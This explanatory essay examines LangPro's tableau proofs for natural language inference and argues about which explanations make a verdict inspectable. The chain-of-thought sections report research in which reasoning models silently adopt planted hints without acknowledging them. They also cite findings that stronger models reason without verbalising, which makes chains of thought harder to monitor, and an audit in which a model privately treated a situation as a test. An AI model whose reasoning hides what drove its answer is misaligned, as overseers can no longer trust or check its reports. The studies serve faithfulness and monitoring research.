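# Tableau proofs as a way to inspect natural language inference decisions

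## Natural language inference and the two ways of deciding it

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a sentence, called the hypothesis, follows from a given text, called the premise. An NLI system returns one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral otherwise. Researchers use the task mainly to test how well a program handles meaning, but it also has uses in question answering and summarization.

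Most current systems are neural networks, which return a verdict without a derivation. A few build a formal proof instead. The main example is LangPro, a theorem prover for English sentences by the computational linguist Lasha Abzianidze. *LANGPRO* (Abzianidze, 2017) describes the prover's proofs as "deductive and transparent". A reader who doubts a verdict can check the steps for an error. Whether this works in practice depends on what the proof contains and on how much other parts of the program have decided before the proof begins.

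Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained the three verdicts to crowd workers with photo captions. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", they gave these sample hypotheses:

- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

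The couch sentence contradicts the premise because the same dogs cannot run and sit at once. This assumes that the pets are the dogs, which neither sentence states.

### When does a hypothesis follow?

In formal semantics, P entails H if H is true in every possible situation in which P is true. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) distinguish two versions of this strict notion in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. "Tom is tall and thin" formally entails "Tom is tall" because the inference holds for any pair of adjectives, whatever they mean. "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only because of what "thin" and "overweight" mean. A program can prove the second inference only if someone supplies a fact connecting the two words.

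NLI datasets mostly use a looser standard, which dates from the first Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) challenge, a 2005 competition that gave the task its older name. Under the organizers' definition, quoted in *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies* (Kalouli, Hu and colleagues, 2023), a text entails a hypothesis if people who read the text would normally conclude that the hypothesis is very probably true, given ordinary background knowledge. By that standard, "Some students managed to pass the exam" may well entail that some students failed. It does not strictly entail this, since the sentence is still true if everyone passed.

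Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this "entailment by democracy". They find it reasonable for studying how people use language but object that it gives no basis for calling an inference correct. People commit systematic fallacies, and a model could score well by reproducing them.

The disagreement is nearly as old as the task. In 2005 Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch wanted annotators to mark which type of inference each problem needed. Manning replied in 2006 that the judges should be careful ordinary readers, not "semanticists or similar academics". The large datasets have mostly followed Manning's approach. Kalouli and colleagues think the clash between logic and common sense explains much of what looks like annotator uncertainty. In their example, a woman is cutting a tomato, and annotators must decide whether she is slicing it. Most people would probably say yes, while a logician would answer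 neutral, because she might be cutting it into squares. A strictly logical prover will therefore be marked wrong on some problems where its logic is correct.

Whether two sentences contradict each other can depend on whether they refer to the same event. Bowman and colleagues consider two sentences about a boat that sank, one placing it in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe one event and neutral otherwise. Always assuming a single event gives absurd results, since a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court would then contradict one about somebody's lunch. Bowman and colleagues reduced the problem by having both sentences describe the same photo, but some of it remained, and workers still disagreed about labels in general. When four more workers judged about a tenth of the pairs, all five labels agreed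 in only 58% of cases, though at least three agreed in 98%.

### Two families of system

A neural model treats NLI as classification. It converts the words of the premise and the hypothesis into lists of numbers, passes these through layers of arithmetic to compute a score for each verdict, and picks the verdict with the highest score. The arithmetic depends on weights, which a training procedure adjusts over many labelled pairs until the correct verdict scores highest more often.

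Training of this kind needs a lot of data, and the RTE sets had fewer than a thousand examples each. Bowman and colleagues collected 570,152 pairs for their Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, which allowed a neural network to perform competitively on NLI benchmarks for the first time. The family now includes general-purpose large language models, which can take the problem as a prompt and write the label. *Let's CONFER* (2025), a study of inference with conditional sentences, tests such models alongside pretrained NLI models.

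A logic-based system first translates the sentences into formulas. "Every dog barks", for instance, might become ∀x (dog(x) → bark(x)), which means that for anything x, if x is a dog, then x barks. A prover then applies fixed rules to the formulas to search for a proof that the hypothesis follows from the premise or contradicts it. If it finds neither proof, the system labels the pair neutral by default.

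In *A Pure Logic-Based Approach to Natural Reasoning*, Abzianidze describes the trade-off as of around 2015. Learned systems were robust but imprecise, and could not combine several facts to reach a conclusion. Logic-based systems were brittle because translating ordinary sentences into a formal language is hard. The criticism of learned systems for failing to combine facts is now dated, since Arkoudas and Batzoglou find that the best language models do well on basic tasks in formal proof. The concern about translation has held up better. Early logic-based systems parsed real text into formal representations and got underwhelming results, and statistical models with much shallower representations took over the field.

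### A tableau proof in six entries

A semantic tableau is a proof method that looks for a counterexample. One assumes that the premises are true and the conclusion false, then breaks these assumptions into smaller parts to see whether any consistent situation fits them. If none does, the conclusion follows.

Take the premises "A or B" and "not A", and the conclusion "B". A could be "the dog is in the garden" and B "the dog is in the kitchen". The whole tableau looks like this:

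```
 1  A or B : true     premise
 2  not A  : true     premise
 3  B      : false    conclusion, assumed false
 4  A      : false    from 2
          /        \
 5  A : true    6  B : true     from 1
    closed         closed
    (4 and 5)      (3 and 6)
```

Each numbered line is an entry, which consists of an expression and a sign marking it as true or false. Entries 1 to 3 set up the counterexample. The rule for a true negation derives entry 4 from entry 2, because A is false if "not A" is true. The rule for a true "or" then splits the tree, because "A or B" can be true in two ways. On the left branch A is true, but entry 4 marks it as false. No situation can satisfy both entries, so the branch closes. On the right branch B is true, which contradicts entry 3, so that branch closes too. Since both branches close, there is no counterexample, and "B" follows.

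Without the premise "not A", entries 2 and 4 disappear and nothing on the left branch conflicts, so the branch stays open. It describes a counterexample in which the dog is in the garden and not in the kitchen.

The test for contradiction assumes the conclusion is true instead of false. With both premises restored, the left branch closes as before, but the right branch now contains B as true twice and has no clash. The premises are therefore compatible with "B", as expected, since they entail it. For a neutral problem, neither the entailment tableau nor the contradiction tableau closes.

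In propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", the procedure always finishes because every step removes a connective and there are finitely many of them. Adding "every" and "some" removes this guarantee. A rule for "every" may apply repeatedly to new individuals, so a practical prover has to stop at some limit. If a branch is still open at that point, the prover has only failed to find an inconsistency there so far.

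### From Beth to LangPro

Lewis Carroll used an early version of the tree method. The Dutch logician Evert Beth and the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka independently published the modern version in 1955, and Raymond Smullyan later simplified it. This work concerned artificial formal languages, whereas natural logic, a separate tradition, tries to reason on something close to the wording of ordinary sentences. *A Brief History of Natural Logic* (van Benthem, 2008) traces natural logic to the traditional logic that came before Frege. Van Benthem recalls that teachers in Amsterdam in the 1960s dismissed this older logic because it supposedly could not handle an inference of De Morgan's: all horses are animals, so all horse tails are animal tails.

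Natural logic revived in the 1980s with a calculus of monotonicity, which determines when a phrase can be replaced with a more general or more specific one. "Some delegates finished the survey on time" entails "Some delegates finished the survey," but "No delegate finished the report on time" does not entail "No delegate finished the report," because "no" reverses the direction of safe replacement. A program can apply this rule without translating the sentence into first-order logic.

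*Natural Logic for Textual Inference* (MacCartney and Manning, 2007) presented the first computational model of natural logic for natural language inference. The model was meant to fall between systems that give up precision for robustness and systems that rely on first-order provers. MacCartney's system, NatLog, could not reason from several premises at once, whereas a tableau can include extra premises as additional entries at the top of the tree.

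Muskens's *An Analytic Tableau System for Natural Logic* (2010) joined the two traditions. Its tableau rules operate on Lambda Logical Forms, which are typed expressions that stand in for the sentences' own linguistic forms. Muskens described the result as the beginnings of a system. Between 2015 and 2017, Abzianidze extended its types, entries and rules, added a parser and a dictionary of word relations, and turned it into a working program called LangPro.

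### The test sets: SICK and FraCaS

Most published results for LangPro come from two English test sets that differ in almost every respect.

SICK, short for Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge, contains about 10,000 sentence pairs. To build it, Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues (2014), in *SemEval-2014 Task 1*, took descriptions of photos and short videos and removed names, dates, numbers and other complications. They then altered the sentences in controlled ways. For example, they turned "A sea turtle is hunting for fish" into a near paraphrase with "food" in place of "fish", a negated version, and "A fish is hunting for a turtle in the sea", which reuses most of the words to mean something else. They paired the resulting sentences to make the problems. Ten crowd workers judged each pair, five for each order of the two sentences, and a majority vote decided the gold label, the answer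 that counts as correct. More than half the pairs are neutral, so a program that always answers "neutral" gets 56.7% right.

Under SICK's strict official definition of entailment, the second sentence cannot be false when the first is true. However, the workers saw only a short example of each relation and no detailed guidelines, and some of the resulting labels are hard to reconcile. Among the SICK problems that Abzianidze prints, a sentence about a woman not wearing a headdress is labelled a contradiction of "A woman is wearing an Egyptian headdress". But a sentence about an Asian woman in a crowd not carrying a black bag is labelled neutral to a sentence in which such a woman is carrying one. Kalouli and co-workers rechecked 3,016 pairs by hand, and *MonaLog* (2019) counts 409 changed labels among them (about 14%). About half of the rechecked pairs were one-way entailments, so the rate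 may not hold for the whole set.

SICK also allows shortcuts. According to Marelli and colleagues, one team in the 2014 competition found that it could detect 86.4% of the contradictions just by checking for negative words. A system can therefore get the label right with very little reasoning, and the label alone doesn't show that this has happened.

FraCaS is much smaller and more deliberately designed. Semanticists wrote it in the mid-1990s as a series of questions, each testing a particular construction, and MacCartney, in *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, converted the questions into hypotheses. It has 346 problems under nine headings, from quantifiers (80 problems) and temporal reference (75) down to verbs (8). Of these problems, 154 have two or more premises. For example, the premises "Neither leading tenor comes cheap" and "One of the leading tenors is Pavarotti" contradict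 the hypothesis that Pavarotti is a leading tenor who comes cheap.

The FraCaS answers are "yes" for 180 problems, "don't know" for 94 and "no" for 31. The other 41 have qualified answers, such as "Not many" to the question of whether any great tenors are poor, and MacCartney had to use personal judgement to give these a standard label. Experts chose the answers, so FraCaS is closer to the logician's standard than SICK is. Some sections have very few problems, though, so a single verb problem accounts for 12.5 percentage points of the verb score.

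### Precision, recall and coverage

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the gold label, is a poor guide to a prover, because it credits every neutral pair on which the prover found nothing. Three other measures separate what the prover establishes from what it misses. Suppose a prover runs on ten problems, of which four are entailments, two are contradictions and four are neutral:

| Gold label | Proved entailment | Proved contradiction | No proof, so neutral |
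|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Entailment (4) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Contradiction (2) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neutral (4) | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Precision is the share of the prover's entailment and contradiction verdicts that match the gold label. The prover issued four and three match, so precision is 75%. Recall is the share of gold entailments and contradictions that the prover found. It found three out of six, so recall is 50%. Coverage is the share of all problems for which it produced a proof, right or wrong, which is four out of ten, or 40%. Accuracy is 60%, and half of the correct answers are neutral problems for which the prover found no proof.

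Precision and recall can differ widely. Abzianidze reports precision of 97.5% and recall of 61% for LangPro on the SICK test portion, so its proofs rarely lead to a wrong label but it misses many inferences. In the ten-problem example, six verdicts are neutral, three of them right and three wrong. The prover found no proof for any of these six problems, so proofs cannot help a reader tell the right verdicts from the wrong ones.

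## What it means for a decision to be inspectable

One of the four proofs in the ten-problem example led to the wrong label. If proofs make decisions inspectable, a reader of all four should be able to find the bad one and point to the step that went wrong. That is a high standard, and "explainable" and "interpretable" often mean something weaker. Those words refer to at least four properties, and a system can have one without the others.

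### Four properties

An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it describes what determined the verdict. A program might answer "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains a negative word, the shortcut that worked well on SICK. Given a premise about dogs running through a field and the hypothesis "The dogs are not outdoors", it would answer "contradiction". The explanation "the hypothesis contains 'not'" would be faithful, though nobody would accept it as a good reason. If the program instead printed "fields are outdoors" beside the label, the explanation would be plausible but unfaithful, because the program didn't use that fact.

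*Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (Abzianidze, 2023) cites several studies in which neural NLI models scored well after seeing only the hypothesis. If a model decides from the hypothesis alone, an explanation that compares it with the premise is unfaithful, however sensible it sounds.

A procedure is interpretable by construction if the steps that lead to its verdict already make sense to a person, so that the record of those steps can serve as the explanation. A verdict can have a faithful explanation even if the procedure lacks this property. For example, if deleting "not" from a hypothesis changes a neural model's label from contradiction to entailment, researchers learn that the word helped determine the label, but the model's intermediate calculations are still as hard to interpret as before.

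Finally, a verdict is checkable in practice if the people who receive it can work out whether it is right with the time and training they have. An interpretable procedure does not guarantee this. *ProofTeller* (Jobanputra, Kovtunova et al., 2025) uses automated reasoners to derive warnings about drones in flight. One proof concludes "warninglvl(d,5)@[0,0]", which means that drone d is now at warning level 5. Every conclusion follows from earlier ones by a stated rule, but the drone proofs contain 9 to 59 conclusions, and the intended reader is a pilot. A human annotator reduced the example to a short message saying that a propeller has detached and the drone is unbalanced.

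An unfaithful explanation can still help someone check a verdict. A reader told that fields are outdoors can confirm this and agree with the verdict, even if the program never used that fact. But the reader has not inspected the decision, and has learned nothing about how the program will handle the next pair. Inspecting a decision means tracing the steps that produced it and judging each one separately.

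### The argument for proofs

The case for tableau proofs as a means of inspection has five premises:

1. The verdict depends on whether the tableau closes.
2. Every entry below the starting sentences comes from a named rule applied to named earlier entries.
3. A person can judge each rule, and each lexical relation (a stored fact about word meaning, such as that pugs are dogs), on its own.
4. The logical forms at the top of the tableau mean what the sentences mean.
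5. Readers who have the proof catch errors.

If all five hold, giving people the proof lets them find the system's mistakes.

Premises 1 and 2 concern design, so a programmer can confirm them by reading the code. Abzianidze's printed tableaux label each step with the rule applied and the numbers of the entries used. Premise 1 is much less useful for neutral verdicts, which come with no proof.

Premise 3 is also mostly a matter of design. The rule for a true "or" is acceptable if, whenever "A or B" is true, at least one of the two branches describes the situation correctly. Anyone who understands "or" can confirm that without looking at the rest of the proof. Lexical relations are harder to judge in isolation because words change meaning with context. Halting a disease is arguably a way of treating it, but halting a train is not. A reader who sees "halt ⊑ treat" (halting is included in treating)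 on its own should reject it as a general fact about English, even if it causes no error in a sentence about medicine. A person can still judge the relation separately from the other proof steps, but may need the original sentences to do so.

Premises 4 and 5 are empirical. Inspecting the rules can't show whether a parser has analysed a sentence correctly, and only experiments with readers can show whether proofs help them.

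Abzianidze calls the decision procedure of logic-based systems "inherently interpretable". This claim needs only the first three premises, and it is a fair description of how such systems work. It would still be true of a prover that interpreted half its sentences wrongly, or one whose proofs no reader could follow. Abzianidze also calls the tableau proofs "user-friendly", which is a claim about readers and so needs something like premise 5. Abzianidze supports it with a simplified example of a proof, which a logician may well find user-friendly.

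### One inference, six explanations

Abzianidze compares proofs with other kinds of explanation using a pair from the second RTE challenge (2006). According to the premise, the drugs that slow down or halt Alzheimer's disease work best the earlier one administers them. The hypothesis is "Alzheimer's disease is treated using drugs", and the gold label is entailment.

In the tableau, the premise introduces a drug, d, that slows down or halts the disease. Marking the hypothesis false means that d does not treat the disease. The "or" then splits the tree into a branch where d slows the disease down and a branch where d halts it. Both branches close because slowing down and halting a disease each count as treating it.

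Someone who doubts the verdict can now point to the step they doubt. For example, a laboratory might have a drug that slows Alzheimer's disease but that no doctor prescribes yet, in which case it may not follow that the disease *is* treated using drugs. This objection applies to the step from "d slows down the disease" to "the disease is treated using d", but not to the handling of "or".

Other formats give the reader different material. The wording in this table is illustrative:

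| Kind of explanation | What a reader might get for this pair |
|---|---|
| Word highlights | drugs, slow down, halt, Alzheimer's disease; treated, drugs |
| Free-text rationale | Slowing or halting a disease is a way of treating it. |
| Chain of thought | The premise mentions drugs that slow or halt the disease. That counts as treatment, so the answer is entailment. |
| Entailment tree | The premise, plus "slowing or halting a disease is treating it", leads to the hypothesis. |
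| Fact-rule proof | Fact 1 (drug d slows the disease) and rule 1 (if a drug slows a disease, the disease is treated using it) lead to the hypothesis. |

The e-SNLI dataset adds human explanations to the Stanford corpus. Crowd workers highlighted the words that mattered for the label, then wrote a free-text rationale using them.

Highlights alone do not show how the marked words relate. Several systems from 2022 and 2023 partly address this by adding relations between phrases, such as "halt" entailing "treat", but they do not show how the relations combine. If drugs slow down *or* halt a disease, inferring that they treat it requires a relation for each verb, since either case might be the real one, whereas if they slow down *and* halt it, one relation is enough. Both explanations could list the same two relations, and only a tableau would show the difference, as a split in the tree. Abzianidze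 adds that a pretrained language model may already contain such word knowledge, so its presence is weak evidence of sound reasoning.

A free-text rationale can state the missing link, but in any words and at any level of detail. In part of e-SNLI, the longest explanations were on average twice as long as the shortest. This variation makes rationales hard to score automatically. On BLEU, a measure of word overlap, mediocre machine-written explanations scored about as well as human ones, so researchers usually compare a sample of 50 to 100 by hand. An even bigger weakness is that a rationale may not show how the model chose its label. The human rationales in e-SNLI explain why people would choose a label, and a model can learn to imitate them while computing its own label from the hypothesis alone.

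A chain of thought is text that a language model writes before its answer. Like a rationale, it can be worded freely and may leave out how "or" works or why slowing a disease counts as treating it. It is tied more closely to the decision in one respect, because the text becomes part of the input the model uses to compute the answer, though the model may still make little use of it.

Entailment trees have more structure. EntailmentBank contains up to 2,000 of them, which trained annotators built from grade-school science sentences, spending about 20 minutes on each. Each tree combines sentences into intermediate conclusions to reach the hypothesis. Every step is therefore a small NLI problem, which the tree leaves unexplained. For the Alzheimer's pair, nearly all the reasoning a doubter would want to see happens inside the single step in the table. The dataset also covers only entailments.

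Gupta (2026), in *From Sentences to Proof Trees*, prompts and fine-tunes language models to generate trees of this kind, and describes the results as "interpretable justifications". A match with an annotator's tree shows that a model can write a good justification, but it doesn't show whether the model used the tree to reach its answer.

In fact-rule datasets such as RuleTaker and ProofWriter, the premise text is a list of facts ("Erin is blue") and rules ("If someone is blue then they are kind"), and a proof links numbered facts and rules to a conclusion. A program can score such proofs exactly, but the sentences are mostly artificial, and someone would have to rewrite the Alzheimer's premise to fit the format. The proofs also leave out how a rule applies to a fact. In one of Abzianidze's examples, the cat likes the rabbit, and anyone who likes the bald eagle does not like the rabbit. It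 follows that the cat does not like the bald eagle, but deriving this requires reasoning backwards through the rule, which people find difficult. The proof lists only the fact and the rule, so a reader can't tell a valid step from a lucky guess. The proof determines the answer if the program derives each conclusion before using it, but may not if a model writes out an answer and a proof together.

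Abzianidze's comparison rates the formats mainly on how natural the sentences are, how complete the explanations are and how reliably a program can score them. None of these criteria concerns whether the explanation determined the verdict. This matters because Abzianidze proposes using LangPro's proofs as data for testing other NLI systems. A neural model might learn from that data to write perfect tableaux that look just like LangPro's. But premise 1 could be false for that model, since nothing would make its label depend on whether the tableau closed.

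### How faithful is chain of thought?

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), one of several recent attempts to define a faithful chain of thought, proposes that the prompt should influence the answer only through the chain. This requires three conditions. Sufficiency means that the chain determines the answer, completeness means that it captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, and necessity means that altering the chain changes the answer. Without necessity, a chain might fit the answer perfectly even though the model worked directly from the prompt.

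A tableau does well by this standard. The sentences can affect the verdict only through the starting entries and what the rules derive from them. Removing an entry that a closure depends on reopens the branch, unless another pair of entries also clashes.

For language models, researchers have to test the conditions by experiment. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes some simple tests, including asking for the answer without any reasoning and replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the reasoning. *Position* (2026) describes changing whatever the chain presented as decisive and checking that the model's behaviour changes accordingly. If a chain about the Alzheimer's pair relies on the drugs slowing or halting the disease, replacing those verbs with "worsen" should change the label.

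In the largest recent measurement, *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. A hint might be a Stanford professor's opinion or a supposed answer key in the question's metadata. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and Young used another language model to judge whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence.

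The chains of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases overall, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied by type of hint. It was 79.4% for a hint about unauthorized access to the answer key, but only 35.5% for a false statement that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

These rates depend on the method. A second way of classifying the same cases put the overall rate at 82.6%. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, but Chen and colleagues reported 39% for that model in 2025. They reported 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a looser standard of acknowledgment may explain the difference for R1. Even at 74.8%, about a quarter of R1's affected chains leave out the hint that changed the answer, and a reader who did not plant the hint has no obvious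 way to tell which ones.

Users who see only the final answer may be worse off. In a rougher keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Acknowledging a hint is also a fairly low bar. A reader who wants to inspect a decision needs to know which steps produced it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this directly. They stopped a model's reasoning after each step, let the model finish 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached its original answer. If *s* is the text so far and *a* the next step, the importance of *a* is

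P(same answer | *s* followed by *a*) − P(same answer | *s*).

In one geometry problem, the model twice remarked, in similar words, that it might have made an error and should look again. The first remark had no effect on the probability of its final answer. The second led it to find a sign error in the position of a point and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

In the main test, only about 1.8% of the steps written by Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, shifted the probability by more than ten percentage points. Other language models were poor at identifying these steps from the text, and the best of them reached about a ninth of the highest score that measurement noise would allow. Training models specifically for this task helped a lot when the final answer was wrong, but much less when it was right.

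Du and colleagues also tested the effect of a hint on 100 questions about whether someone had behaved badly. The share of reasoning chains with at least one step that mattered fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it. The model still wrote out its reasoning, but in most cases the hint had already determined the answer.

This measure cannot be used as it stands to compare a tableau with a chain of thought, because a deterministic prover reaches the same result however often it is restarted. Every step would have an importance of zero, even the steps the proof needs. Du and colleagues note the same effect for a strong model evaluating a logical expression. A tableau instead shows which entries clash at each closure, and a reader can follow the numbers from those entries back to the sentences. The exact rates may also not carry over to NLI, because Young used general-knowledge and science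 questions and Du and colleagues used mostly mathematics.

More capable models may make the problem worse. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better base models can solve more without writing out any reasoning, and that some kinds of training give a model more control over what its chain of thought contains. They call these imperfect indicators, but expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models scale. Lindsey (2026), at Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

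### Isn't a weight matrix a complete record too?

A defender of neural models could object that anyone with the weights can see the whole calculation. The verdict is the label with the highest score, and every number in the calculation comes from a known operation on known earlier numbers. The network therefore satisfies its own versions of premises 1 and 2. A full printout of the calculation would be perfectly faithful, more so than any chain of thought.

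This is correct, but it only shows that a complete record is not enough to make a decision inspectable. The printout lacks premise 3. If one of the weights is 0.37, a reader can check that the computer multiplied by 0.37, but not whether 0.37 is true, because the number alone is not a claim about words or the world. "Slowing a disease down is a way of treating it" is such a claim, and a doctor who has never seen a tableau can dispute it.

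A reader can judge a tableau proof's verdict by checking the proof's parts separately. If every rule preserves truth, every lexical relation is true and the logical forms are accurate, the verdict must be right. Checking a neural network's weights one at a time can't establish that its verdict is right.

Size is only part of the difference. A proof with a million entries could satisfy premise 3 at every step but fail premise 5 because it would be useless to a human reader. A network with just fifty weights, which would fit on a page, might still have no part that a reader could call correct or mistaken.

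The reply depends on how well people understand networks, and that could change. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers gave up too early on reading networks neuron by neuron, after finding almost no neurons they could interpret in the last layer of an early image model. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements in architecture, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret, and that most neurons are now understandable even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, the parts of a network have meanings, and the contrast with a tableau is less sharp than the example of a single weight suggests. Premise 3 would still require more than knowing what a neuron detects, such as words for medical treatment. A reader would also need to know what the network infers from it, in a form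 that could be right or wrong.

Another approach is to translate a network's internal state into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one model to describe the numbers inside a language model and a second to reconstruct the numbers from the description. A description that permits a good reconstruction must carry some information about the original state. The descriptions are plausible and grow more informative over training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they helped reveal cases where the model's internal state represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The descriptions are easier to read than the raw numbers, but they may misrepresent the internal state because the training does not explicitly reward faithfulness. The researchers therefore had to corroborate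 their findings by other methods.

The large laboratories have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Smith and colleagues write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems in 2025. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey writes that its priorities have shifted substantially over the past year, towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring for misaligned thinking that models do not put into words and tracing the causes of particular incidents. Such work may show what influenced a given verdict, but it does not yet produce a sequence of steps that a reader can accept or reject one by one.

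## How a tableau proof reaches a verdict

A reader can accept or reject each step of a LangPro tableau. Abzianidze illustrates this with the premises "Several pugs bark" and "Every dog which barks is vicious" and the hypothesis "No pug is evil". The verdict is contradiction because, if the premises are true, some pug barks, so it is a vicious dog and therefore evil, which the hypothesis rules out. The proof has 17 numbered lines, two of which rely on facts about word meaning.

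### What an entry contains

An entry has up to four parts, separated by colons: a modifier list, a Lambda Logical Form (LLF), an argument list and a truth sign. This entry has all four, and means that it is true that c barks loudly in Paris:

```
in Paris : loudly bark : c : T
```

The LLF, here `loudly bark`, consists of the sentence's words in their dictionary forms, with each function written before what it applies to. "Every dog which barks is vicious" becomes `every (which bark dog) (be vicious)`, where "every" applies first to a description and then to a property. A parser and a conversion program produce the LLFs before the proof begins. Each word also has a grammatical type, such as noun or verb phrase, which helps determine which rules can apply to it. Abzianidze omits the types from the printed trees to make them easier to read.

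The argument list contains whatever the LLF applies to. For example, `pug : c : T` means that c is a pug, where c is an individual that the prover introduced and no sentence names. When there are two arguments, the object comes first, so `love : [Mary, John] : T` means that John loves Mary.

The prover can move an argument from the LLF to the list and back without changing the meaning, which helps it line up entries. In an example from *Natural Theorem Proving for Natural Language* (Abzianidze, 2020), the entry `some (little bird) fly : T` becomes `some : [little bird, fly] : T`. Its conflict with `no : [little bird, fly] : T` is now easy to find, because the two entries differ only in "some" and "no".

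The modifier list is for adjectives and adverbs that the prover has set aside. Suppose c is a beautiful red car and the prover needs to show that c is a beautiful car. It has to remove "red", but "red" is inside the phrase that "beautiful" modifies. The prover therefore sets "beautiful" aside, drops "red", and puts "beautiful" back:

```
beautiful (red car) : c : T
beautiful : red car : c : T
beautiful : car : c : T
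beautiful car : c : T
```

Most entries have an empty modifier list, and entries for whole sentences have an empty argument list. Abzianidze omits empty lists, so a starting entry is just an LLF and a sign.

### Two tableaux for each problem

LangPro builds one tableau to test for entailment and another to test for contradiction. With premises P₁ to Pₙ and hypothesis H, the starting entries are:

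```
Entailment:     P₁ : T, ..., Pₙ : T, H : F
Contradiction:  P₁ : T, ..., Pₙ : T, H : T
```

Each set describes a counterexample to the relation under test, and closing every branch proves the relation. In the abstract of *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations*, Abzianidze reverses this principle by writing that a proof requires the counterexample not to have been refuted. In the body of the paper, Abzianidze correctly writes that a relation is proved when the search for a counterexample fails.

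The two results together determine the verdict:

| Entailment tableau | Contradiction tableau | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Open | Entailment |
| Open | Closed | Contradiction |
| Open | Open | Neutral |
| Closed | Closed | Depends on the version |

Both tableaux can close only if the premises cannot all be true, since the hypothesis has to be either true or false. In classical logic everything follows from such premises, so logic alone does not determine the label. The prover in Abzianidze (2015), *A Tableau Prover for Natural Logic and Language*, returned "entailment" in this case and flagged the problem, while the 2017 version returns "neutral".

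Real premises are rarely inconsistent, but a bad parse can make them so. The parser's analysis of one SICK sentence, "Someone is cooking okra in a pan", implied that someone is an okra. Given the fact that nothing is both okra and a person, the prover found the sentence inconsistent. To avoid wrong verdicts from such sentences, Abzianidze had the prover check each sentence for consistency before working on the whole problem.

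### The rules in the pug proof

Four rules do most of the work in the pug proof. A and B stand for any suitable expressions.

| Rule | Entry | What the rule adds | Which individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| True "some" (∃T) | some A B : T | A : c : T and B : c : T | c is new |
| True "every" (∀T) | every A B : T | A : c : F on one branch, B : c : T on the other | c is already on the branch |
| True "no" (NO_T) | no A B : T | A : c : F on one branch, B : c : F on the other | c is already on the branch |
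| False conjunction (∧F) | and A B : c : F | A : c : F on one branch, B : c : F on the other | c is the one in the entry |

If some A is B, the first rule names an individual that is both. The same rule applies to "several" and "a". The name has to be new because the sentence does not identify the individual. If the prover could reuse c, it could wrongly conclude from "Some pug barks" and "Some pug sleeps" that some pug barks and sleeps.

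If every A is B, any individual either is not an A or is a B. If no A is B, any individual either is not an A or is not a B. Neither sentence implies that any A exists, so the rules for these sentences apply only to individuals already on the branch.

The rule for a false conjunction also covers "which". A dog which barks is something that is a dog and barks, so if c is not a dog which barks, either c does not bark or c is not a dog. A minor fifth rule, AUX, drops auxiliary words, so it turns `be vicious : c : T` into `vicious : c : T`.

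Two closure rules end branches. The rule for inclusion closes a branch that contains A : c : T and B : c : F if A ⊑ B, meaning that B is true of everything that A is true of. For example, pug ⊑ dog because every pug is a dog. Every expression includes itself, so this rule also closes a branch that marks the same expression as both true and false of c.

The rule for exclusion closes a branch that contains A : c : T and B : c : T if A | B, meaning that A and B are never true of the same thing. Abzianidze uses it to prove a contradiction between "Every athlete who loves Mary lost" and "Some runner who adores Mary won". The runner c adores Mary, so c is an athlete who loves Mary and must have lost. But c also won, and the branch closes because won | lost. Someone can win one race and lose another, but the two entries do not mention a race, so the proof assumes that both sentences are about the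 same one.

### Pugs, dogs and evil

The full contradiction tableau looks like this, with each split shown as two indented branches:

```
 1  several pug bark : T                        premise
 2  every (which bark dog) (be vicious) : T     premise
 3  no pug (be evil) : T                        hypothesis
 4  pug : c : T                                 from 1
 5  bark : c : T                                from 1
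 │
 ├── 6  which bark dog : c : F                  from 2
 │   ├── 8  bark : c : F                        from 6
 │   │   10 closed                              5 and 8
 │   └── 9  dog : c : F                         from 6
 │       11 closed                              4 and 9, pug ⊑ dog
 │
 └── 7  be vicious : c : T                      from 2
     12 vicious : c : T                         from 7
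     ├── 13 pug : c : F                         from 3
     │   15 closed                              4 and 13
     └── 14 be evil : c : F                     from 3
         16 evil : c : F                        from 14
         17 closed                              12 and 16, vicious ⊑ evil
```

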